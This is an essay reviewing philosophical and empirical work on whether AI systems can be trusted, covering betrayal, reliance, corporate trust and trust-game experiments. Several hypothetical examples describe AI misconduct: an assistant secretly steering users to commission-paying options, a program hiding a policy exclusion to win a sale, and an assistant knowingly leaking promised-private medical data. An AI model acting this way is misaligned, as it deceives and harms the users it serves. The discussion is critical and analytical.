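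Machines do not respond to trust or blame as people can. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al observes that a car is no less likely to break down because its driver counts on it, and that YouTube will not recommend better videos to people who trust its algorithm. Shouting at Google Maps about a wrong route will not improve the next one, whereas a friend who hears our complaint may behave differently in future.

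The argument explains why we can trust some things that are not human. Dogs can respond to our trust, and so can a hospital, through the people who work in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions or robots only if such trust shared important features with trust between people. Al proposes responsiveness as one such feature.

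But people often trust without signalling it. A man may leave his diary in a drawer for years, trusting his flatmate not to read it, without ever mentioning it. If the flatmate reads it, the man can rightly feel betrayed. Al could answer that the flatmate knows what people generally expect and can respond to that. The requirement would then be only that the trustee *could* respond if it knew it was trusted.

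Some machines may already come close to this. If a user tells an AI assistant that she will take whatever dose it suggests without asking a doctor, a well-designed assistant will be more careful than if she wanted the dose for a novel. Her dependence changes its behaviour and makes her safer. But a change in behaviour cannot be enough for trust, since lift doors also stay open when a sensor detects someone in the way. Al would need to say what the assistant lacks that a dog has, which is hard to do without returning to motives or feelings. Al's published argument avoids this difficulty by covering only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. Ryan's argument has the same restriction, and an assistant that gives medical advice, writes programs and plans journeys does not fit that description well.

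### Generative AI as a source of information

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) asks only whether we should trust generative AI, which produces text and images, to inform us. He distinguishes trust in persons from "object trust", such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, and argues that generative AI deserves neither.

An informant deserves personal trust only if she presents what she believes to be true. Pritchard borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But a pupil who gave up his own creationist beliefs because of her lessons would probably feel betrayed if he found out that she did not believe what she taught. On Pritchard's view, generative AI can be neither sincere nor insincere. It learned to imitate human answers from huge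 amounts of human writing and does not understand them, so, like a thermometer, it neither believes nor disbelieves what it outputs.

He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand anything. The disagreement matters because, as Semler notes, the most popular theories of belief do not require consciousness, and on some of them a system has beliefs if its behaviour follows the right pattern. A system that learns by imitation could still have beliefs, since children also learn to speak partly by imitating people.

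Pritchard holds that object trust requires safety, which he distinguishes from reliability. A parachute is reliable if it opens 99% of the time, and safe if it could not easily have failed to open. A parachute that nearly fails on every jump because of a design fault may still be reliable, but nobody should trust it. Skydivers carry a second parachute so that one small fault cannot kill them.

He argues that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but she does not know that it has lost, because a few balls falling differently would have made her a winner. Most of us would be appalled if a friend tore up our ticket just because of the odds. Someone who reads the result in a respected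 newspaper does know, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

According to Pritchard, generative AI is reliable but unsafe. It usually gives correct answers, but it also invents facts and sometimes the sources cited for them. When a user objects, it usually admits the error at once. A confused expert would have been trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably keep defending the false claim. Pritchard therefore attributes these errors to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether an answer is true.

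The ready admissions are weaker evidence than Pritchard suggests. A system indifferent to truth should withdraw correct answers as readily as false ones when a user objects, so one that withdrew mainly false answers would be showing some sensitivity to truth. Safety also varies with the question. An assistant could easily be wrong about the title of an obscure article, but hardly about the capital of France. His argument therefore works better for particular kinds of question than for generative AI as a whole. If the visitor's assistant looks up the market on a current map, its directions may be as safe as a passer-by's.

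Unlike Ryan, who thinks we can rely on AI, Pritchard thinks we should not rely on generative AI alone for information, though we can gain knowledge with its help if we check what it tells us. His conclusion is also less permanent than Ryan's, because he says developers could make AI worthy of object trust by making it safe, and he leaves open whether some future AI might understand what it tells us and so qualify for personal trust.

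### Who should answer for what machines do

Ryan, Véliz and Al all think we should direct our blame, and where appropriate our trust, at the people and organisations that design, use and supervise AI. In Ryan's example, eBay buyers rely on the site's algorithms to show them suitable products, but they trust the company to deal with fraud. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that we can trust a whole network of people and machines, just as a passenger who gets bad service can resent an airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan thinks this example counts against them, because the passenger resents the airline and need not resent its software.

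These writers also object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it lets people avoid responsibility. Véliz argues that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, those who built them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"* parodies makers who say that they built the system but "it learned stuff and it's not under our control anymore." Even a member of the European expert group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025) quote him in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, along with a paper by Johann Laux and others, which argues that the European Union emphasizes trustworthiness for a strategic reason, namely that people who trust AI will use it more, which will benefit the economy.

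This is a serious criticism of how companies and governments talk, but it does not show that trust in machines is impossible. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work even though the employee is a full moral agent. The law could likewise hold AI companies liable for what their machines do, whether or not the machines are moral agents.

Some writers would therefore keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" and define it better. *Keep Trusting* proposes using it for the ethically important choices that people make in designing and using these systems. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest that trust belongs to a network that includes the system, its makers and the people who supply its information. In practice this is close to Ryan's position, since humans still carry the responsibility. But when everyone in a network shares responsibility, each can blame someone else, so a user also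 needs to know who owes her what.

### Friends and services

Bruce Schneier has a different reason for not treating AI as we treat people, which concerns the companies that control it. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023), a talk he expanded in a 2025 column of the same title, distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. We have interpersonal trust in friends because we know their morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and it depends mainly on laws and security technology. To send a parcel across town, someone can ask a friend or pay the post office. Either may deliver it, but only the postal arrangement can grow into a worldwide service. An Uber passenger can get into a stranger's car because the company tracks and rates them both. Much of this social trust is reliance by the betrayal test.

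Schneier argues that people confuse the two when they think of a company as a friend, and that companies profit from the confusion. He calls this a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. He expects AI to make the error more common because an assistant talks like a person, learns intimate details about its user and may be hard to do without. The assistant could also be what he calls a double agent. If it recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel is the best choice for her or has paid the AI company a commission.

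This argument would hold even if the assistant had something like goodwill, because its owner could change its instructions without telling the user. It also makes the advice to trust developers instead look too simple, since corporations, according to Schneier, are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with." He therefore wants governments to make AI companies behave reliably through laws that require them to disclose how they train their systems and that limit how much those systems may spy on or manipulate users. The penalties for breaking these laws would have to be large enough to matter. He also wants universities, nonprofit groups or governments to build public AI models as an alternative to corporate ones.

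He criticises laws such as the EU AI Act for regulating AIs instead of the humans behind them. That seems overstated, since the Act places its duties on the organisations that provide and use AI systems. But most of those duties concern safety, fundamental rights and transparency, and a system can meet such standards and still favour its owner's interests over its user's.

In the 2023 talk, Schneier proposed a stronger duty, which already applies to doctors, lawyers and accountants. The law requires these fiduciaries to act in their clients' best interests, because they cannot do their work without unusual access to their clients' lives. An AI assistant needs similar access, so the company behind it could owe its users the same loyalty. If the visitor's assistant then sent her past a good market to a worse one that paid commission, the company would have broken a commitment to her, and she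 could rightly feel betrayed by it. The duty would be harder to apply to a company than to a family doctor, because directors also have duties to the company and its shareholders, and the law would have to establish whose interests come first.

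## The view that artificial agents can be trusted

If the law made AI companies loyal to their users, as Schneier proposes, the visitor could trust the company behind her assistant. Some philosophers think she could also trust the assistant itself, but they disagree about what that requires. Some say the assistant need only work so smoothly that she stops thinking about it. Others say it must have a proper function, take part in social life or make commitments.

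### Trust as not questioning

When climbers speak of trusting their ropes, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes them literally. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A climber with this attitude immediately accepts that the rope will hold and tends to dismiss doubts about whether she should accept it. Strong evidence, such as a visible cut in the rope, can still make her stop and check. Nguyen thinks we need this attitude because our limited minds cannot keep checking everything we depend on.

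A beginning climber halfway up a wall relies completely on her rope, but she may be unable to stop worrying even if she knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use. One training method has beginners jump off just above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them. According to Nguyen, they trust the rope only then. He lost this kind of trust in other drivers after one swerved across the road and hit his car head-on. He thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer depend on them without constant suspicion.

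Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and tries to show that objects can betray us too. People say that their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them, although neither ever promised them anything. He argues that when we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of ourselves. We are only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses, but we react much more sharply when a car's steering fails. A search engine can become part of us in this way because it directs our attention almost as our own minds do.

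People do trust technology without questioning it, and this has risks. Someone who starts using a fitness tracker without much thought may find that its daily score has changed her reasons for exercising. A search company can change what its users notice by altering its rankings without telling anyone. Nguyen calls people gullible if they let new technology into their lives too readily.

It is less clear that this attitude is the kind of trust that makes it fitting to feel betrayed. A driver whose steering fails is shocked, but the steering has not wronged her. Nguyen says he is not trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism, and he describes the reaction as a type of betrayal "or at least close neighbor" of it. He does argue that betrayal depends more on closeness than on commitment, since a payroll clerk who fails to do her job may make us furious without making us feel betrayed.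 But this example suggests at most that betrayal requires closeness as well as commitment. Nguyen thinks that his account and the usual theories of trust between people describe two forms of trust, both of which let us do more by drawing on the world outside us.

His account also fits a climber's trust in her rope better than it fits trust in artificial agents. He suggests that farmers do not feel betrayed by the weather because it is so obviously independent of them that they never try to make it part of themselves. People can easily absorb a program that looks up a phone number into their own thinking, but an assistant that spends an afternoon planning a journey, and decides how to do it, is more like a colleague. The more independently a machine acts, the less we can learn about trusting it from the climber's trust in her rope.

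### What a machine is supposed to do

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with trustworthiness. Governments and companies have published many lists of the qualities that trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness and transparency, but the lists do not explain why those qualities belong on them. Simion and Kelp propose that being trustworthy means having a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations, where the context determines how strong is enough. A machine's obligations come from its functions. These include design functions, which depend on what its makers intended, and etiological functions, which depend on history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting for a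 similar reason.

When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the one that comes from history rather than design. They imagine a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the simplest and most common tumours because it was not designed to. The program does everything its designers planned, yet it is clearly less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours. Their account explains why, since such programs continue to exist partly because they find tumours. It also explains why different programs need different qualities to be trustworthy. A program that scores loan applicants should be able to explain its results, because people need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic program has less need to explain itself to patients, who could seldom follow the explanation.

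This account does not require the machine to have feelings, goodwill or character, but it does require more than reliability. If an office printer always warms up noisily at nine, the staff may use the noise as a signal to start work, but the printer does nothing wrong if it is silent one morning, because giving signals is not its function. Even so, a thing can fail to do what it is supposed to do without betraying anyone, as when a heart stops pumping blood.

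History can also be a poor source of obligations. Suppose video feeds survive because they keep people watching long after they meant to stop, which makes money for the companies running them. A feed that did this well would be performing the function that explains why such feeds exist. Simion and Kelp could reply that the function has to benefit users, but then the obligations would come mainly from users' interests rather than from the feed's history. A completely new kind of machine has no history, so its obligations could come only from its design, and the problem of the badly designed cancer program would return. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to their paper, holds that trustworthy AI requires not only reliable technology but also trustworthiness in the other agents involved, which gives people back much of the moral responsibility.

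A machine's obligations could also come from its role among people. A program that marks exams would then owe students the same fairness as any other examiner, even if it were the first of its kind and its designers had not thought about fairness.

Mark Coeckelbergh had already based trust on social relations in *Can We Trust Robots?* (2012). On what he calls the contractarian-individualist approach, people start out as separate individuals and then decide whether to trust one another, as they might decide whether to sign a contract. He prefers a phenomenological-social approach, on which people find themselves in relationships that already involve trust. Robots can enter these relationships because people experience them as neither human beings nor mere tools. A family that talks to a household robot every day may come to trust it without deciding to. On this view, trust depends less on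 what is inside the robot than on how it appears to people, its role in their lives and what their culture leads them to expect.

This is a plausible account of how trust begins, and it resembles Løgstrup's view that people trust before they have reasons to. But people can fall into trusting relationships with swindlers, so the account does not show that the trust is deserved. Coeckelbergh recommends adjusting people's expectations and robots' appearance, which makes sense only if a robot can seem more trustworthy than it is.

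### Trust as a choice of concept

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) suggests asking which concept of trust it would be best to have, as well as which one we already have. He draws a parallel with astronomers, who in 2006 adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because they thought the definition fitted the best theories of how planets form. He wants a good concept to distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and help people cooperate, make sense of our feelings when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. He compares concepts that apply only to full agents with wider ones like Nguyen's, and finds no clear winner as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

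Viehoff's case for a draw is weakest on the feelings. He argues that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people, since he is only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online appointment. He suggests that failures of trust all involve the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist also experiences when a bow fails during a concert. But even small failures of trust differ from surprises, because the student owes her teacher at least an apology, while Kant would have owed his neighbours nothing if he had surprised them by sleeping in.

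Viehoff's argument about distrust is better. Ryan and Al worry that talk of trustworthy AI excuses the companies behind it. Viehoff replies that a narrower concept of trust also has a drawback, because if nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust it either. A person could then only decide not to rely on it, which may be impossible if her employer or a government office makes her use it. When she says she distrusts the system, she tells its designers that it falls short of a standard she holds it to. Viehoff compares this to the therapeutic trust of parents who lend a teenager the car.

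Viehoff leans tentatively towards a compromise like Philip Nickel's. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose as it should. If it fails, she blames its designers. But as Viehoff points out, someone who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone seems to have trusted the engineer, not the phone. People can also distrust the company that made a system, which puts more direct pressure on those who can change it.

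Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the dispute has gone on too long, and starts from what people want when they use AI. They want their reliance on it to be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can actually do. Suppose a program reads 90 out of 100 chest X-rays correctly. A doctor follows it on 85 of those 90, and correctly overrules it on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Her reliance is then appropriate in 93 cases, too little in 5 and too much in 2.

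Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who does as well as his colleagues with the same program but takes far longer. He studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. It seems natural to say that Bob trusts the program less than they do. Ferrario therefore treats trust as a quantity present to some degree in all reliance. It is higher when the user puts less effort into monitoring the system, and when she expects to gain more from relying on it, for example because she has become more confident that it will be right. Bob's checks reduce his trust now, but what he learns from them may justify more trust later.

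This makes trust much easier to study. Researchers could add explanations to a medical program, for example, and see whether doctors gradually check it less without making more mistakes. But Ferrario achieves this by setting aside the question of betrayal. On this account, people trust an alarm clock more if they do not set a second one. Ryan could accept this and say that Ferrario has given a good account of reliance.

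*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), a survey of the debate by Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi, keeps the formula that Ferrario wants to abandon, on which trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but treats the two parts separately. There are two main approaches to showing that a system is reliable. One is transparency, which means being able to see how the system reaches its results. The other is computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a system's results, even if they cannot see how it reaches them, when there is good evidence that the process usually gets things right. This evidence can include tests, expert assessment and the system's past record. Separating the two parts is useful because much of what companies and governments call trustworthy AI concerns only reliability, which leaves open whether a machine can betray anyone.

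### Assistants and their developers

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when trust in an AI assistant is justified. They all work at Google or Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants. They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developers, and that this trust is justified only if both are competent and aligned with the users' values and interests.

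| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It acts in line with the user's values and interests |
| Developer | They are able to build such an assistant | They have the skill, motives and commitments to build one that serves its users |

Competence is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability, and alignment combines what they call benevolence and integrity. Each condition can fail separately. A medical assistant trained on an online forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses may give convincing but dangerous advice that its developers never wanted. An assistant can also work exactly as its developers intended and still fail its users, as Schneier's double agent does.

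Manzini and colleagues accept that machines lack the motives and commitments on which trust between people depends. They still speak of trust because users are uncertain about what AI systems will do. The systems are complex and opaque and have some freedom in how they carry out a task, so they are harder to predict than a simple tool. But uncertainty is not enough for trust. Farmers are uncertain about the weather, yet they can only rely on it, not trust it. Manzini and colleagues themselves say that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone, so by the betrayal test the trust they describe is trust in the developers.

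Their advice about evidence does not depend on the word "trust". They want users to have evidence about how developers design and test the assistant, how the company behaves, and how outside bodies oversee it. They point out that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust.

### Companies as a test case

A company has no feelings of its own. Its staff may be upset when it loses money, but the company feels no pain in addition to theirs. If people can nonetheless trust companies, then a trustee does not itself have to feel anything, and the objection that machines cannot be trusted because they lack feelings is much weaker.

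Katherine Hawley had doubts about trust in groups. According to Viehoff, Hawley was inclined in her 2017 work on organisations to equate an institution's trustworthiness with its reliability. On that view, we would lose little by saying only that a rail company is reliable or unreliable. Some philosophers, whom Manzini and colleagues follow, use the term "confidence" instead. Like Schneier's social trust, confidence rests on rules and laws. A patient can have confidence in a hospital without knowing anything about its staff's motives.

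The philosopher Miranda Fricker replied to Hawley that institutions can have commitments and obligations, and that when they do, it is right to speak of trust. Suppose two water companies have supplied water containing lead for a year. One tested the water properly, but a laboratory error hid the problem. The other knew about the lead and concealed the results. Both were equally unreliable at supplying safe water, but only the second betrayed its customers. This difference supports Fricker's view, because reliability alone does not capture it.

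A sceptic might say that those customers trusted the company's managers, and that "the company" is only shorthand for them. This is often true, but not always, because a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, as Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) discusses. Suppose three directors must decide whether their company can tell parents that a toy is safe. They agree that it is safe only if both the paint and the battery are safe, and they vote on each part.

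| | Is the paint safe? | Is the battery safe? | Is the toy safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on the paint and the battery, it has to conclude that the toy is safe, although two of its three directors think it is not. When it then tells parents that the toy is safe, it gives an assurance that most of its directors would not give personally. Parents can still hold the company to that assurance, so a company's commitments are not just the sum of its members' personal ones.

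Even if companies can be trusted, it doesn't follow that machines can be trusted in the same way. Companies respond to complaints through people who can feel ashamed, understand why a customer is upset and persuade their colleagues to change course. Two of the three directors in the example disagreed with the company's conclusion, but parents can ask any of them to explain it. An AI assistant has people around it, including those who built it, but none of them takes part in each of its decisions the way directors take part in a company's.

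Suppose an insurance company that has promised to warn customers about anything their policies do not cover gradually replaces its staff with programs. A program then hides an exclusion from a customer because this makes a sale more likely. If the directors wanted such sales, or didn't care how the program made them, they have betrayed her. If they took every reasonable precaution, the company still owes her compensation, but it is much less clear that it has betrayed her. People therefore seem to contribute something important to trust in companies. This could be their feelings, or only their ability to understand a complaint and act on it. We cannot learn which from real companies, because their staff have both. Trust in companies shows that a trustee need not have feelings of its own, but not that trust would survive if nobody involved felt anything.

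### Whose commitment is it?

According to Hawley's theory, the visitor can rightly trust her assistant only if it has commitments to her. Suppose she asks it to warn her half an hour before the market closes, and it says it will. She sits down in a café, no warning comes, and she misses the market. It looks as if someone has broken a commitment to her.

One answer is that the commitment belongs to the company that made the assistant. This may hold even if nobody there has heard of her or her trip to the market. If a shop assistant promises to keep a coat for a customer until Friday, the shop is committed even if its owner never hears of the promise. In the same way, an AI assistant might make commitments on behalf of its maker, or of a business that uses it to deal with customers. The visitor could then feel let down by the company, which would have made its promise through the assistant.

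Some computer scientists locate commitments in the machine's design instead. Ferrario describes an approach called contractual trust, which Alon Jacovi and colleagues developed in 2021, partly from Hawley's work. It treats the functions that people ascribe to a system as contracts, and a system is worthy of trust if it works as it is supposed to in its context. Simion and Kelp object that a badly designed machine could meet all the commitments in its design, like the cancer program that misses common tumours. If a machine's commitments come from its design, the program can't gain further ones from its role as a cancer-detection program, although Hawley allows commitments to come with a role. Those further commitments would need a design for cancer-detection programs in general, and no such design exists.

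Simion and Kelp also object that Hawley equates trustworthiness with avoiding unfulfilled commitments, so a self-driving car that refused every destination would count as perfectly trustworthy. Hawley could reasonably accept this, because someone who never promises anything may be of little use to her friends but does not break her word to them.

Whether an assistant could have a commitment of its own is a harder question. Hawley's theory helps the case for machines because it does not depend on why the trustee keeps the commitment. It also requires the trustee to take care not to make commitments beyond its competence. An assistant fails this requirement if it says "I'll remember that" when it will keep no record after the conversation ends. A better assistant would do much of what we ask of a person who makes a promise: check that it can send the warning, say so if it cannot, and tell the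 visitor if something later prevents it.

But a commitment also has to last, and the company can change the assistant's instructions overnight or replace it with a version that has no record of the conversation. When a company's staff change, the law and the company's records make clear that the company is still bound by its promises. Assistants generally have no such arrangement, and they cannot stop their makers from overriding what they have agreed to do. For now, it therefore seems best to treat most of an assistant's commitments as those of the company that makes or uses it. People could solve these problems of control and continuity without giving a machine any feelings.

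### What still divides the two sides

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Ryan could agree that people stop questioning their search engines, that a diagnostic program can fail to do what it is supposed to do, and that less monitoring makes reliance more efficient, but he would call all of this reliance. Nguyen and Ferrario do not claim that a rope or an X-ray program can wrong anyone.

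A disagreement remains about cases in which no person is at fault. Suppose an AI assistant promises to keep a user's medical details private. It understands the promise and could keep it, but knowingly passes the details on to help it finish another task. Its makers tested it carefully, warned users about the risks and could not reasonably have prevented what it did. Those who think machines can only be relied on, rather than trusted, must say that nobody betrayed the user and that she suffered something like an accident. Those who think an artificial agent can have commitments of its own can say that the assistant betrayed her.

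Whether the assistant betrayed her or only malfunctioned affects what she can sensibly do next. If it betrayed her, it makes sense to demand an explanation from it and consider whether to forgive it. If it only malfunctioned, its apology means nothing, and she should ask the company to repair it. Which response is right depends on whether something can have obligations to others if nothing matters to it.

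## Whether people trust machines as they trust people

Everyone who uses an AI assistant has to decide how far to depend on it, though few ask whether a machine can have obligations. Researchers have asked people whether they trust machines, had them play games for money with machines, recorded their feelings afterwards and checked whether they cheated. The findings depend a good deal on which of these the researchers measured.

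### What people say

Most people seem to find it natural to say "I trust the AI", which should sound like a loose way of talking if people can only rely on machines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose participants thought it perfectly normal to speak of trusting an AI, but odd to speak of trusting the moon or a number. The moon is more predictable than any AI system, so these people were not using "trust" to mean predictability alone. But nobody gives the moon a job to do. A climbing rope would have been a harder comparison, because people also say they trust their ropes, though few of them would think a rope had wronged them by breaking.

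Better evidence comes from the grounds on which people judge AI. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust (confidence that a system works accurately and reliably) from moral trust (confidence that it is ethical and sincere). The first is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability, and the second to benevolence and integrity. People strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons might be more efficient. In a study of 20 AI systems, people's overall trust depended more on perceived performance for Google Maps and more on perceived morality for killer drones. Some of these moral judgements may be about people, though, since someone who says that a drone lacks integrity could be thinking of the army that sends it.

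In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half said they were willing to trust AI in general. They trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or the systems that employers use to manage staff. A separate review of over 500 studies in 62 countries expressed average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and scores ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia, with the United States and Canada in between. People in different countries may understand the questions or use the scale differently, so these scores don't establish that Malaysians would depend on a given machine more than Spaniards would. Other surveys have found high trust in emerging economies such as Nigeria and India. This may partly reflect confidence that governments there will regulate AI well, which would be trust in the state more than in the machine.

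People who trust other people more also trust machines more to some extent, as would be expected if ordinary trust extended to machines. In England, the tendency to trust people and the tendency to trust automation correlate at about 0.45, so differences in one account for about a fifth of the differences in the other. Studies in Germany and Singapore found weaker correlations. People therefore seem to have a general readiness to trust that covers both, but most of what makes someone trust or distrust machines must come from elsewhere.

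A small study appears to show the opposite of the English correlation, but the two are compatible. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. For each one, the students chose a guide from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult and a priest. They chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%, and those who trusted people less chose the chatbot more often. But they had to choose one of the five, so a student who distrusts adults, friends and priests will end up with the chatbot even if she doesn't think highly of it.

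People's answers are also a poor guide to what they think or do. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then rate it. Three-quarters rated it as conscious, but when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. They talked about how well the conversation flowed, how fast the replies came and whether the chatbot understood their point of view. Many of them may never have considered whether it was conscious until the researchers asked. Everett and colleagues report a study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their minds about equally after advice from either.

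### Sending money to a machine

Games with real money avoid some of these problems, because people have to act on their trust. But when a program takes the receiver's place in a trust game, it is harder to say what the game measures. A person who returns money gives up something he could have spent, while a program has no use for money and so loses nothing by returning it and gains nothing by keeping it. Everett and colleagues think this is a reason to be cautious about using the game with AI at all. The sender also has to guess how the program will behave unless the experimenter tells her, and experimenters have told senders very different things.

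Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, told participants exactly what they were playing against. The 387 participants, most of them students, each played one of three versions of Berg and colleagues' $10 game. In the first, senders faced another person. In the second, they faced a "robot", a computer program that picked its return at random from those human receivers had made after getting the same amount. In the third, the same kind of robot played on behalf of a person, who made no decisions and kept whatever the robot did not return.

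| Receiver | Median amount sent | Senders who sent nothing | Senders who sent all $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $6.50 | 13% | 32% |
| A robot | $6.00 | 7% | 24% |
| A robot playing for a person | $6.00 | 5% | 19% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but each version had only 71 to 85 senders, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a dollar. In an earlier experiment with a different game, Wu et al. (2016) found that people cooperated with robots and humans at about the same rate, and came to trust the robots more completely.

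People sent as much money to Schniter's robot as to other people, but this may not mean that they trust robots as much. The robot copied earlier human players, and the senders knew this. A sender who thought that most people return a fair share had the same reason to send money in all three versions, so she may have been trusting those earlier players rather than the robot. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal amounts partly for this reason. The result is better evidence about whether people send money out of generosity. When the robot played for nobody, no one benefited from the money it kept, yet people sent just as much. This is surprising, because Kovacs and colleagues found that generosity predicted sending better than expected returns did. It suggests that people who have no one to be generous to will still take the risk for their own gain.

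In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a real language model as the receiver and varied how human it seemed. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, replied at varying speeds, used informal language, and showed warmth and interest in the user. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Each participant then received 100 points, which were worth money, and could send some of them to the AI. The humanlike design made people see the chatbot as more human and write more messages to it, but it did not change how many points they sent. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

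The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the AI. The humanlike design raised these ratings in Brazil, while in Japan the humanlike appearance lowered them unless the chatbot was also warm. These national differences are uncertain because only about 100 people per country used each version. Two features of the study also limit what can be concluded from the main result. The least humanlike chatbot still held a fluent conversation, so nobody played with anything that seemed really mechanical. The researchers also told players that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Taken literally, this means the AI would keep everything it received, so a friendly manner would give players no reason to send it money.

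Whether senders are wise to trust such a receiver depends on what it would return. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to measure how much 20 language models expect receivers to return. They showed each model five earlier exchanges and asked it to predict what share of the tripled money the next receiver would return. They used its prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times, so that its predictions gradually came to reflect its own expectations instead of the original examples. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human average of about 37%, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected receivers to return less.

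Yan and colleagues use these expectations to measure how trustworthy the models are. However, their instructions asked each model to imagine that it was a researcher predicting what other players would do, and someone who expects little of others can still be honest. They checked the expectations against GPT-4.1's own choices as a receiver and found a correlation of 0.82. A calculation that began by treating every possible return as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.79. The study is therefore better evidence of what language models have learned about human behaviour than of how trustworthy they are.

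### Repaying a machine's trust

A sender only has to expect a good return, but a receiver has to give up money to be honest, and people in that position behave very differently towards machines. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used a simplified trust game. The first player could end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the second player could gain an extra 60 cents by taking the 100 points. Some participants played with another person and others with an AI agent, which chose to cooperate as often as people in the same position had.

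They also tried the prisoner's dilemma, "chicken" and the "stag hunt". In chicken, each player does best by pushing ahead while the other gives way, but both get nothing if neither gives way. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, and defecting brings a smaller but certain reward.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
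| Trust game, as first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would. In the trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to trust them, and 79% expected this of a human. Low expectations of the AI therefore do not explain why they kept the money. They took advantage of the AI when they could profit from it, and beating it was not their main aim. In the stag hunt, a player who expects her partner to cooperate can finish ahead of him by defecting, but she earns less than if she had cooperated, and few people did this to the AI.

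In a final game, the human moved first and let the game continue. The AI then also let it continue, although it had nothing extra to gain and could lose everything, so its kindness was harder to attribute to self-interest. The human could now keep all $2 or split it equally. Among those who reached this point, 43% of people paired with another person split the money, compared with only 22% of those paired with the AI.

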